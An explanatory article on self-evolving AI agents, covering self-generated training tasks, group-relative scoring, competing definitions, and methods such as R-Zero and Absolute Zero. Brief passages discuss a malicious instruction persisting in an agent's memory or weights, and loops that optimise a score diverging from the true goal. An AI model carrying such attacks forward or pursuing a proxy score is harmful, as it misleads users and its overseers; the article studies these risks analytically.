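# Self-Evolving AI Agents: What Makes an Agent Improve on Data It Generates Itself

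## What happens in one round of self-improvement?

A self-evolving AI agent is a program that makes its own practice material, scores its own attempts without human involvement, changes itself according to the scores, and starts again from the changed version. One pass through that cycle is a round. One reason to build such agents is that expert-written problems and answers are expensive, and the number of experts is limited. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) raises a more fundamental concern that once a model matches the people who grade it, their grades may no longer carry enough information to improve it.

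Each of these agents runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, the computer picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the picks are random, asking the same question eight times can produce eight different answers, and self-improvement depends on that variety. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which change during training but not during ordinary use.

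A language model only turns text into more text. To act over several steps, it needs a scaffold, which consists of instructions, memory, tools, and the code that connects them. In a coding agent, the scaffold gives the model a bug report, then runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the text until the tests pass or the budget runs out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents an agent as a pair, $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at time $t$ and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, so changing either one produces a different agent.

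### Two ways to change the weights

In fine-tuning, someone chooses examples of good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable, so the model learns to imitate them. The procedure doesn't push the model away from bad answers, because the training data contains none marked as bad.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, distinguishes two versions by how attempts are scored. Preference tuning uses a learned model of what people like, while the other version uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. According to *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning for reasoning requires a question, a worked solution and an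 answer, while reinforcement learning against a checker requires only the question and the answer, since the model supplies the working.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlap more than their names suggest. An agent that samples its own answers, throws away the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest is already doing a crude form of reinforcement learning, in which wrong answers are ignored rather than penalized. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, describes this whole family of methods with one formula. The methods differ in where the attempts come from, what scores them, and how much each score changes the weights.

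### Eight tries at one task

In each round, a proposer sets a task, a solver attempts it, and a verifier scores the attempts. One model can play all three roles, though an ordinary program often does the verifying.

Take a small coding task of the type that Absolute Zero used. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input, and the solver has to predict the output without running anything:

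```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += i * x
    return total

f([3, 4, 5, 7])
```

The function multiplies each odd number by its position in the list and adds up the products. Python counts positions from zero, so the result is 0×3 + 2×5 + 3×7 = 31. The proposer doesn't need to work this out, because the verifier is the Python interpreter. Running the function once confirms that the task is valid and produces the right answer.

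The solver then tries the problem eight times. Suppose three tries give 31, four give 46 because they count positions from one, and one gives 38 because of an addition error at the last step. The verifier scores each 31 as 1 and every other answer as 0, so the success rate is three in eight.

To turn those scores into an update, most current loops use group-relative scoring, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced under the name GRPO. Earlier recipes trained a second model, about as large as the first, just to predict what score to expect. Group-relative scoring uses the average of the group instead. With $r_i$ for the score of try $i$, its advantage is

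$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The average in the example is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right try gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. Training then raises the probability of every token in the three right tries and lowers it for every token in the five wrong ones. Every step in a try gets the same value, so the try that was correct until the last addition gets −0.77 even on its correct steps. To keep the update small, training limits how much a change in any token's probability can count in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

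The next round starts from the new weights. If one model plays both proposer and solver, both roles have changed, and the next function may have two nested loops. A real round covers a large batch of tasks, often with more attempts per task (*DeepSeekMath* used 64).

Scoring with Python matters because, without an interpreter, the verifier might have taken the solver's most common answer as correct. That answer would have been 46, with four votes out of eight, and the update would have reinforced the counting mistake. An answer that the trainer treats as correct because the model gave it most often, without anyone checking it, is called a pseudo-label. With either scoring method, the loop is closed in the sense that no person supplies answers, scores or approval, and each round starts from the agent the last one produced. Only the voting version is strictly closed, because all its supervision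 comes from the model itself.

Tasks with many steps rarely have a single output to compare. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer therefore explores an environment, chooses a task and completes it first. The loop saves the environment's final state, and the solver's attempts count as successful if they reach that state.

### Why eight right answers teach nothing

If all eight tries had given 31, each would have scored 1, the same as the average, so every advantage would be zero. The advantages would also be zero if all eight answers were wrong. In both cases, the weights don't change, except possibly through the drift penalty.

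Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for right-or-wrong scores. If $k$ of $G$ tries are right, the update points from the wrong tries towards the right ones, and its strength is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is also the standard deviation of the scores. For groups of eight that gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | Strength of the update |
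|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 |

The agent learns the most from a task when half its attempts succeed, but it learns nearly as much when the split is slightly uneven. One success in eight attempts still gives two thirds of the maximum, and the big drop is between one success and none.

If the solver's chance of success on a task is $p$, a group of $G$ tries is unanimous, either all right or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight tries, that is under 1% for a task the solver gets right half the time and about 66% for one it gets right one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal. More tries help, but capturing 95% of the signal that a very large group would give takes 11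 tries on the first task and 69 on the second.

*DAPO* (2025) uses a simpler method. It discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In its experiments, the number of all-right groups kept rising during training, which means a fixed list of tasks becomes less useful as the solver improves. A proposer helps because it can keep supplying tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time.

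This applies to scoring by comparison. A loop that instead fine-tunes on its correct answers would train on all eight 31s, making the model more likely to do what it already does. If all eight answers were wrong, that loop would have nothing to train on either.

### What an update can change

The agent could also have used the four tries that reached 46 to change something other than its weights. It might save a note in memory that `enumerate` starts at zero, add an instruction to write each position next to its number, or build a tool that traces loops step by step. If it had access to its own code, it could add a second check before returning an answer. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) groups the options in much the same way: changes to the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them.

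Ren and colleagues describe the trade-off between training the weights and editing the scaffold. Training is slow and expensive, but the gain can spread across many kinds of task. Scaffold edits are quick and easy to undo, but they tend to depend more on the situation that prompted them. Either change must outlast the task, which is one of the formal criteria for self-evolution. A correction that exists only in the current conversation will improve the next reply but is lost when the conversation ends.

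Not every role has to change. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) trains only the solver. Its frozen proposer writes a pool of tasks and then mutates them, and the loop selects tasks near the limit of what the solver can do. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the proposer, the solver and a judge, one after another, in every round.

### From Good's argument to loops without task data

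The idea of self-improvement is much older than language models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good gave no procedure for this, but *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described one in theory. A Gödel machine is a program whose starting code includes a proof searcher and axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the payoff and the code itself. The program rewrites itself only when the searcher finds a rewrite and a proof that making it now has a higher expected payoff than leaving the code alone. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher too. Because the machine needs a proof, it must pass over any improvement it cannot prove, however large. Language-model loops drop this requirement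 and accept changes based on scores from a sample of tasks, which makes them practical to run but also means they can get worse.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built an early loop of this type on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers, and the loop kept whatever reasoning reached the right answer. Fine-tuning on that reasoning produced the model that generated the next batch. Each fine-tuning run started from the original weights to avoid overfitting. Failed questions gave no training signal, so in a second pass the model saw the correct answer and reasoned backwards to it. STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did not need known answers. Its model graded its own replies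 out of five and trained on pairs of its best and worst. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and it still started from 3,200 instruction examples written by people.

The loops of 2025 and 2026 dropped the starting tasks as well. Absolute Zero had one model set and solve coding tasks, and R-Zero, according to *SPADE* (2026), split the roles between two copies of one base model. The label "zero data" is an overstatement, because it applies only to the tasks. The underlying models had already trained on enormous amounts of text, and the judge in J-Zero began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring model built outside the loop. Still, J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the two loops that Chu and colleagues compared it with got worse after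 two rounds.

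## When does an agent count as self-evolving?

The two loops that got worse after two rounds were self-evolving in the same sense as J-Zero, which kept improving for ten. The "conditions" for self-evolution can therefore mean membership conditions, which a system must meet to count as self-evolving, or success conditions, which its loop must meet to improve the agent. Anyone who knows how the system works can check the membership conditions before the first round, but finding the success conditions takes experiments. The two are easy to confuse because nearly every definition mentions improvement.

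Researchers agree that an agent counts as self-evolving only if its own experience changes it in a lasting way. They differ on how much of that process the agent has to run itself.

### From broad definitions to narrower ones

Gao and colleagues start from a formula:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Here $\Pi_j$ is the whole agent when it meets task $j$, $\tau_j$ is the record of its attempt, $r_j$ is the feedback, and $f$ is whatever procedure turns these into the next agent. The formula rules out very little, since $f$ could be an engineer who reads the log and rewrites the instructions, so they add three criteria. The agent's experience has to drive the update, the update has to change later behaviour and not just the current reply, and the system needs some way to explore or start learning on its own initiative, even if it also uses data that someone collected earlier. These criteria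 exclude ordinary distillation, where a model trains on another model's answers and its own record has no influence on which answers it sees. They set no further threshold, but regard full autonomy as an aspiration and place existing systems on a scale from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution", where an agent diagnoses and reconfigures itself.

Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, define self-evolving agents as autonomous systems that keep optimising their own components through interaction with an environment, to adapt while staying safe and performing better. They add three laws in the style of Asimov's laws of robotics, each subordinate to the one before. An agent must stay safe and stable while it changes ("Endure"), keep or improve its existing performance ("Excel"), and be able to optimise itself without help ("Evolve"). They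 concede that current systems fall far short of this. The methods they review are much more ordinary optimisation loops that stop at a target score, and the inputs may include a training set with known answers. By that standard, a program that tunes an agent's instructions against a few hundred labelled questions would count as self-evolving.

Other definitions put more weight on persistence. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, does not count an agent as evolving if it resets after every task, however sophisticated its reasoning within the task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. Editing code is a coding agent's normal work, so a change counts as evolution only if it affects how the agent handles later tasks.

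*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires directed optimisation, autonomous control and changes that persist across sessions. Optimisation is directed if a signal of success, such as a score or a written critique, guides the changes. Control is autonomous if the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step, although designers may set outer limits.

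The control requirement is very demanding if read literally. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues graded its own replies, but the researchers decided how many iterations to run and that each one would update the weights. Lin and colleagues still count it as self-evolving, so in practice they seem to require only that nobody intervenes between steps.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a less demanding definition, which does not mention a success signal. Under this definition, an agent is self-evolving when its own observations, actions, feedback or records update some reusable state inside the running loop and so change its later behaviour. Reusable state can be weights, memory entries, tools, skills or workflows.

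### Who sets the goals, scores the attempts and writes the update?

The most exact test comes from Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*. The survey is about agents that work directly with images, screens or robot controls, but the test carries over to text. It starts with four criteria for the loop:

- Autonomy: once the loop starts, no person supplies goals, actions, scores or approval. Anything in place beforehand is allowed, including an answer key that people wrote.
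- Freshness: the experience comes from the current agent, or from one a few updates old. A batch of attempts that the starting agent made once, and that later rounds keep reusing, fails.
- Durability: the update changes a part of the agent that outlasts the attempt, and changes what the agent does on at least one task. Training only the proposer fails if the solver goes on behaving as before.
- Recurrence: the cycle runs more than once, and each round's result is the agent that starts the next.

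A loop that meets all four conditions is an autonomous learning loop. To be self-evolving, it also needs self-reference, meaning that the agent itself chooses the goals, produces the feedback or writes the update. If it does none of these, Jiang calls the system a fixed loop.

Jiang fills in a provenance table with a row for each job and a column for each party that might do it. More than one party can share a job. The table below combines the entries for SimpleVLA-RL, which trains a robot-control model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and VisPlay, which trains a model to reason about images.

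| Job | A person, during the run | Something fixed beforehand | The environment | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goals | – | SimpleVLA-RL, VisPlay | – | VisPlay |
| Producing the feedback | – | SimpleVLA-RL | – | VisPlay |
| Writing the update | – | SimpleVLA-RL, VisPlay | – | – |

SimpleVLA-RL draws its tasks from a fixed pool, scores the attempts with a success check in the simulator, and updates the weights with a standard training algorithm. People built all of this before the run and do nothing during it, so the loop is autonomous. It is also a fixed loop, because the agent doesn't choose the tasks, the scoring or the training algorithm.

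VisPlay starts with a collection of existing unlabelled images, but a questioner inside the model generates the questions about them. The feedback comes from a vote among the model's own answers. The agent therefore produces both its questions and its feedback, and either would be enough for it to count as self-evolving. It still does not write its own update, because the training algorithm is fixed, as in SimpleVLA-RL.

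The hard part is deciding when to enter the agent in a row. It belongs in the goals row only if the choice of tasks depends on the agent or its record. A proposer that the loop trains qualifies, and so does a simple rule that allots future attempts according to past success. Discarding unanimous groups, as *DAPO* does, doesn't qualify because it doesn't change which tasks are drawn next. In the feedback row, Jiang counts any judge that descends from the agent, even a frozen copy of its starting version, since models tend to favour their own output and a copy shares that bias. Comparing each score with the group's average doesn't count. In the update row, the agent's model has to write something beyond the raw record of its attempts.

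Whether STaR counts as self-evolving depends on its update rule. This 2022 loop fine-tuned a model on reasoning that reached a known answer. That step alone would be a fixed loop, because people supplied the questions and answers and a program did the filtering. Jiang classes STaR as self-evolving because of its second pass, in which the model wrote new reasoning for the questions it had failed. ReST-EM, a related method that trains on whatever passes the filter, is a fixed loop.

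Jiang applies the test to sixteen established types of method. Four are self-evolving by definition, including self-play, the type Absolute Zero belongs to. Five contain both self-evolving systems and fixed loops. Seven don't qualify, including reinforcement learning from human preferences, where the agent does none of the three jobs. The survey covers only agents with a large general-purpose model at their core, so it excludes AlphaZero, the game program that learned by playing against itself.

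Self-reference is a weaker requirement than strict closure. Absolute Zero meets the self-reference requirement because its model sets the tasks, even though a Python interpreter supplies the scores. Autonomy is also a weaker requirement than it may sound, since a loop can use thousands of answers that people wrote before the loop started.

### Four borderline cases

The definitions classify borderline systems differently. Some of the classifications below are stated in the papers, and the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

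| Case | Chen, Feng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory file that stores every interaction unedited | In | Out | Out |
| Reflexion | In | In | In |
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed task set with checked answers | Out, if training ends before deployment | Unclear | Out, unless the agent's record steers the choice of tasks |
| A person approves every update | In | Out | Out |

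An agent that appends every conversation to a file and searches the file before each reply fails both tests. Lin and colleagues exclude such systems, including MemGPT, because nothing steers the accumulation towards better performance. Jiang's rule excludes them because the file holds only the raw record. The agent would pass both tests if it wrote itself a lesson after a failure, such as a note that `enumerate` starts at zero. A harder case is an agent that stores everything but retrieves only the entries from tasks that went well. It uses the success signal when it reads its memory instead of when it writes, and Lin and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether that counts as steering.

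Leaving the file out also makes the definition less suited to its purpose. Lin and colleagues study security, and one of their main worries is that a self-evolving agent can carry an attack forward in its weights, memory or tools, while a reset clears the attack from a static agent. An unedited memory file can also carry a malicious instruction forward. For security purposes, Chen, Feng and colleagues seem to have the better definition, since they include any agent that writes state which later steers its actions, whether or not anything selects for quality.

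Reflexion, a method from 2023, has an agent attempt a task, write a critique of what went wrong, and try again with the critique in memory. It meets all three definitions, but Jiang notes that a critique written for one task improves no other task. Under the rule in *SEA-Eval*, a version that dropped its critiques at the end of each task would not count as evolving. The disagreement is over whether a change must outlast an attempt or a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term even more loosely. It sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves, and its category of "deployment-time self-evolution" includes an agent refining a single answer, even though that improvement disappears when the episode ends.

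Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of problems with an answer key is the most important case, because so much evidence about training comes from it. Fang and colleagues count it as self-evolution, and Gao and colleagues treat learning from rule-based rewards as one form of self-evolution. Jiang classifies systems by how they pick their problems, and so counts the language model Kimi k1.5 as self-evolving and Tülu 3 as a fixed loop. This distinction can seem too fine, since two such systems could share a checker and an update rule and differ by a few lines of sampling code.

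The distinction is still worth keeping, because fixed loops are the natural comparison group. If an agent that writes its own tasks gains ten points, a researcher needs to know how much the same agent would have gained from a fixed task list on the same budget to tell whether writing the tasks mattered. If both systems are called "self-evolving", a gain from ordinary reinforcement learning can be mistaken for evidence that self-generated tasks help.

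The definitions split differently on human approval. Lin and colleagues and Jiang both exclude loops in which a person approves each update. Chen, Feng and colleagues include an authorisation check in the update step. The agent proposes changes, and a rule selects among them based on how useful each appears and the evidence that it is safe and permitted. Their definition does not rule out a person giving that permission.

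Whether a loop is autonomous depends partly on when people review the agent. If a laboratory runs ten rounds unattended and then decides whether to release the result, the loop was autonomous while it ran. The loop fails Jiang's test if the same people review the agent after every round and can reject it, even if they never reject anything. Each rejection brings in information from outside the loop, and rejecting one bad update in a hundred may prevent the other ninety-nine from going wrong. We can therefore learn little from such a system about how a loop would behave without the reviewer.

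A definition meant for safety, by contrast, should still include systems whose changes a person reviews, because a tired reviewer who approves everything does nothing to reduce the risks. Human supervision is also the norm. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish systems where a person reviews each change, systems where automatic signals drive the changes while people audit the outcomes, and closed loops that generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review. They put nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the second group.

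So the right definition depends partly on the question. The looser definition works well for tracing how an attack or a bad habit persists, because lasting influence is what matters there. Jiang's definition is the most useful for asking what makes an agent improve on data it generates itself, because it separates what the agent contributed from what people prepared in advance.

### A self-evolving agent can get worse

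None of these definitions makes improvement a test of membership. Gao and colleagues come close, since they require an "explicit objective" of improving future performance, and they write that objective as

$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

where $U$ is the agent's score on task $\mathcal{T}_j$. This describes what a designer wants from the update procedure $f$. An agent with a badly chosen $f$ still evolves, and its scores fall. Lin and colleagues likewise require a signal that steers towards better performance, but the signal can be wrong. Jiang defines the learning loop explicitly without assuming steady gains, and points out that the loop climbs whatever score it has, which may differ from the true goal. The "Excel" law of Fang and colleagues does demand that performance hold up, but they offer the laws as guiding principles.

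Leaving improvement out of the definition is sensible. Otherwise, "self-evolving agents improve" would be true by definition, and the evidence would exclude every loop that collapsed. Nobody could tell whether a system was self-evolving until its run ended, and even then the answer might depend on the benchmark.

A process can be called self-evolution and still make agents worse. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) describes an experiment on skills, which are documents written by experts to explain how to do a job. Agents consult them as they work. Models repeatedly rewrote these documents without any task, test run or judgement to guide them. Agents using the rewritten versions did worse for every model on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds their SkillsBench scores had fallen by 15 points on average. The rewriting moved each document closer to what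 the model would have written from the topic alone, and the expert knowledge that the model would not have included was lost first. Restoring that knowledge recovered much of the lost performance.

The study has "self-evolution" in its title, but its procedure doesn't meet most of the definitions above. The model edited itself without using a success signal or any attempts at tasks. The result therefore shows what happens when a model edits itself with no experience to learn from, and isn't evidence against loops that do learn from experience.

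### Recursive self-improvement asks for more

Good's intelligence explosion also requires each improved machine to be better at designing machines than the one that designed it. An agent can gain ten points of accuracy every month without getting any better at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that the best current agent is not necessarily the one that would produce the strongest descendants.

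*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of improvement: the system acts better, its teaching procedure gets better, or the improved procedure goes on to improve itself. Only the third is fully recursive. A loop that trains a solver with the same fixed algorithm every round can make large gains through the first kind alone.

Opinions differ on whether to define recursion by how a system works or by what it achieves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) defines it by how the system works. The paper distinguishes local improvement, which ends with the episode, from persistent adaptation, which carries over into later episodes, and recursive development, which changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. Jiang also defines recursion by how the system works, and treats recursive self-improvement as a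 special case of self-evolution in which the system rewrites its own improvement procedure. Some agents do this by rewriting their own code.

A purely structural test is too weak because many ordinary loops pass it. When one model is both proposer and solver, every weight update changes the proposer, and so changes how the next round's tasks are generated, even if the proposer gets no better at generating them.

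*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) judges a system by the successor it helps to build. The system shows positive recursive gain if that successor is a more efficient improver, meaning that it either needs less work for a further step of comparable size or gets a bigger step from the same resources and information. One such gain is not enough for recursive self-improvement, which requires every later system to produce a similar gain in the successor it helps to build. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 attempts to raise its success rate from 40% to 50%. If the new version needs only 600 for a comparable further step, that is recursive gain. If it needs 1,000 again, the agent is still improving, but no more efficiently than before. Equal percentage gains may not be comparable steps, though, because going from 50% to 60% may be harder than going from 40% to 50%. An agent that had become a better improver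 could therefore still need more attempts.

Speed in calendar time is a poor substitute for this measure. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work, for example when more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

Chen, Wang and Qu use the evaluator to distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the process of improvement. J-Zero retrains its judge every round, so it is closer to the recursive end than Absolute Zero, whose evaluator is a fixed Python interpreter. But retraining can make a judge worse, so systems that change their evaluator risk losing the original goal and won't necessarily improve faster.

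*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, to mean AI helping with AI research and development, which leads to better AI that helps more. "Self" here describes only the structure of the process, so recursion in this sense does not depend on self-evolution. A company whose models write the training code for their replacements could fit this description even if no individual agent ever updates itself.

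There is still little evidence that agents meet the stricter criterion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing later ones. They found no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and they warn that repeated optimisation by itself does not show recursion.

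## How does an agent make its own training tasks?

Most self-evolving agents change the tasks they practise on but never the procedure that improves them. Choosing those tasks is a control problem. The loop measures how often the solver succeeds at the tasks the proposer generates, compares that rate with a target, and adjusts the proposer. It has to keep adjusting because each update changes the solver.

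A useful task must be valid, meaning that it has an answer or a reachable goal and that the verifier can recognise success. It must also differ from the other tasks in the batch. The solver must not have mastered it already, but must have some chance of solving it. Each condition is easy to meet alone, since "What is 2 + 2?" is valid and no solver has mastered an unsolved conjecture. It is hard to meet all of them at once, thousands of times per round, without a person checking.

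### Why a 50% success rate teaches most

Suppose the solver gets a task right with probability $p$, and the verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0. The average score is then $p$. A right attempt is $1-p$ above the average and a wrong one is $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The last form shows that the variance peaks at $p = 1/2$ and falls to zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails.

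Variance matters because it also sets how fast the solver can improve. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises $p$ fastest, which is the gradient of $p$. Let $g_{+}$ be the average direction that makes the solver's right attempts more probable, and $g_{-}$ the same for its wrong attempts. Then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_{+} - g_{-})$$

The bracket is the difference between right and wrong attempts, which is what the solver can learn from the task. The variance in front of it limits how much the solver learns. The variance is 0.25 for a task the solver gets right half the time and less than 0.05 for one it gets right one time in twenty. Group-relative scoring also divides by the standard deviation, which leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the flatter curve that Bay and Yearick found.

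This is a rule about small steps. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, justify it differently, by the distance between the current solver and an optimal one, which they bound from below by $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the regularisation. If "optimal" means the best solver under a penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the current one, the exact distance is

$$\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

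and their expression is an approximation to it that works when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta = 1$ the exact distance peaks at a success rate of 42%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it peaks at about 10%. So a hard task may have the most to teach a solver that is free to move a long way, even though the next small update gains most from a task at 50%.

The rule also doesn't measure whether a task teaches the solver anything useful. When the solver can only guess the answer to a true-or-false question, its success rate is 50% and the variance is at its maximum, but it has nothing to learn from its correct attempts.

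### R-Zero: a reward for disagreement

R-Zero turns the rule into a reward for the proposer. It starts with two copies of one language model, one to propose mathematics questions and the other to solve them, and trains them in turn:

1. The proposer writes a batch of questions. Its instructions ask for new competition-style problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
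2. The solver, which stays frozen at this stage, answers each question ten times. R-Zero has no answer key, so it uses $\hat{p}$, the share of answers that match the most common one, in place of the success rate. The reward is $1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 1/2|$.
3. The loop groups near-duplicate questions and subtracts a penalty equal to the group's share of the batch. The result cannot go below zero, and a question in the wrong format gets zero.
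4. After five updates, the proposer freezes and writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the loop keeps those where between three and seven answers agree.
5. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, with its own most common answer as the pseudo-label.

Suppose six of the ten answers to a question agree. The reward is $1 - 2\,|0.6 - 0.5| = 0.8$. If the question and its near-duplicates make up a fifth of the batch, its reward drops by 0.2 to 0.6. A question unlike any other in a batch of 128 loses less than 0.01.

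Three rounds of this raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, from 42.6 to 49.9. When the solver learned from an untrained proposer's questions, the score reached 45.0. Training the proposer mattered less for the 8-billion-weight version, which scored 48.6 before training, 52.1 with the untrained proposer and 53.7 with the trained one.

The duplicate penalty and the filter both improved scores in Huang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model. Removing the penalty lowered the mathematics score by 3.3 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 1.7. The filter had a larger effect on general reasoning, where the score fell from 31.2 to 26.7 without it. They attribute this to ambiguous questions, which tend to scatter the solver's answers and so fall outside the band that the filter keeps.

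The questions did get harder, as the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, judged against reference answers from GPT-4o. The pseudo-labels also became less accurate as the questions got harder. Using separate models for the two roles also helped. A single model doing both peaked at 47.3 after the first round, while the two-model version kept improving until the third and reached 49.1.

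*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, alternates between five updates to the proposer and ten to the solver. The solver's accuracy reward drops sharply each time new questions arrive. A working controller should produce this drop, because without it the new questions would be no harder than the previous batch.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* uses the same score to select questions from its frozen proposer, but makes the duplicate penalty ten times as large. A question whose near-duplicates fill a tenth of the pool therefore scores zero.

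### Absolute Zero: tasks with a checkable answer

R-Zero works without an answer key, but it relies on the solver's vote to decide which answers are correct. Absolute Zero avoids this by using only tasks that a Python interpreter can check. Each task is built from a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to recover whichever part is missing.

In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. The list-summing function from the first section, with the answer 31, is an example. In abduction, the solver gets the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. For the same function and the output 31, the original list `[3, 4, 5, 7]` works, but so does `[0, 31]`. The verifier therefore runs the program on the proposed input and compares outputs, rather than requiring the original input. In induction, the solver gets some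 input–output pairs and a short description and writes the program. The verifier tests it on held-out pairs, so a program that only lists the given cases fails.

Before a program enters the loop, the interpreter checks that it runs without error and returns something. The loop also rejects programs that use certain sensitive packages, such as those that access the operating system. It then runs each remaining program twice and rejects any whose outputs differ, because a program with random output has no single right answer. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and has to write something different, which encourages variety. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

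Instead of using the 50% rule, Zhao and colleagues give their proposer zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The table compares the two rewards with the variance, treating R-Zero's agreement share as a success rate.

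| Success rate | Variance, as a share of its maximum | R-Zero reward | Absolute Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A reward that favors hard tasks is safer here than it would be in R-Zero, because Python supplies the answers, so a 10% success rate means the task is hard. R-Zero takes its answers from the solver's vote, and low agreement may just mean the question is bad.

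Absolute Zero raised the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of code and mathematics tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model trained only on code tasks. The best earlier model in the comparison, ORZ, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-curated problems. But ORZ started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and from that same starting point Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2.

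Task variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer. The general model scored 46.8 with the full setup, 45.4 without a reward for proposing, 43.8 when the proposer couldn't see earlier examples, and 43.3 with deduction tasks alone.

### Agents that use tools

A mathematics question can be a single sentence, but a task for an agent that books flights needs a database of flights, a customer with a request, and a way to check whether the booking was right. A model that generates such a task from scratch will often produce an impossible one, like changing a reservation that doesn't exist.

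The Self-Challenging Agent, described in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), therefore calls the available tools to find out what is there before it writes a task. Each task has four parts: an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases. Everything except the instruction is code. Suppose the instruction is to exchange a blue shirt in an order for a medium. The example solution makes the correct exchange, a failure case might exchange the wrong item, and the checking function inspects the order database afterwards. The loop runs the checking function on the example solution and each failure case, and keeps the task only if the example passes and every failure case fails. The example shows that the task is possible, and the failure cases rule out a checking function that would accept anything.

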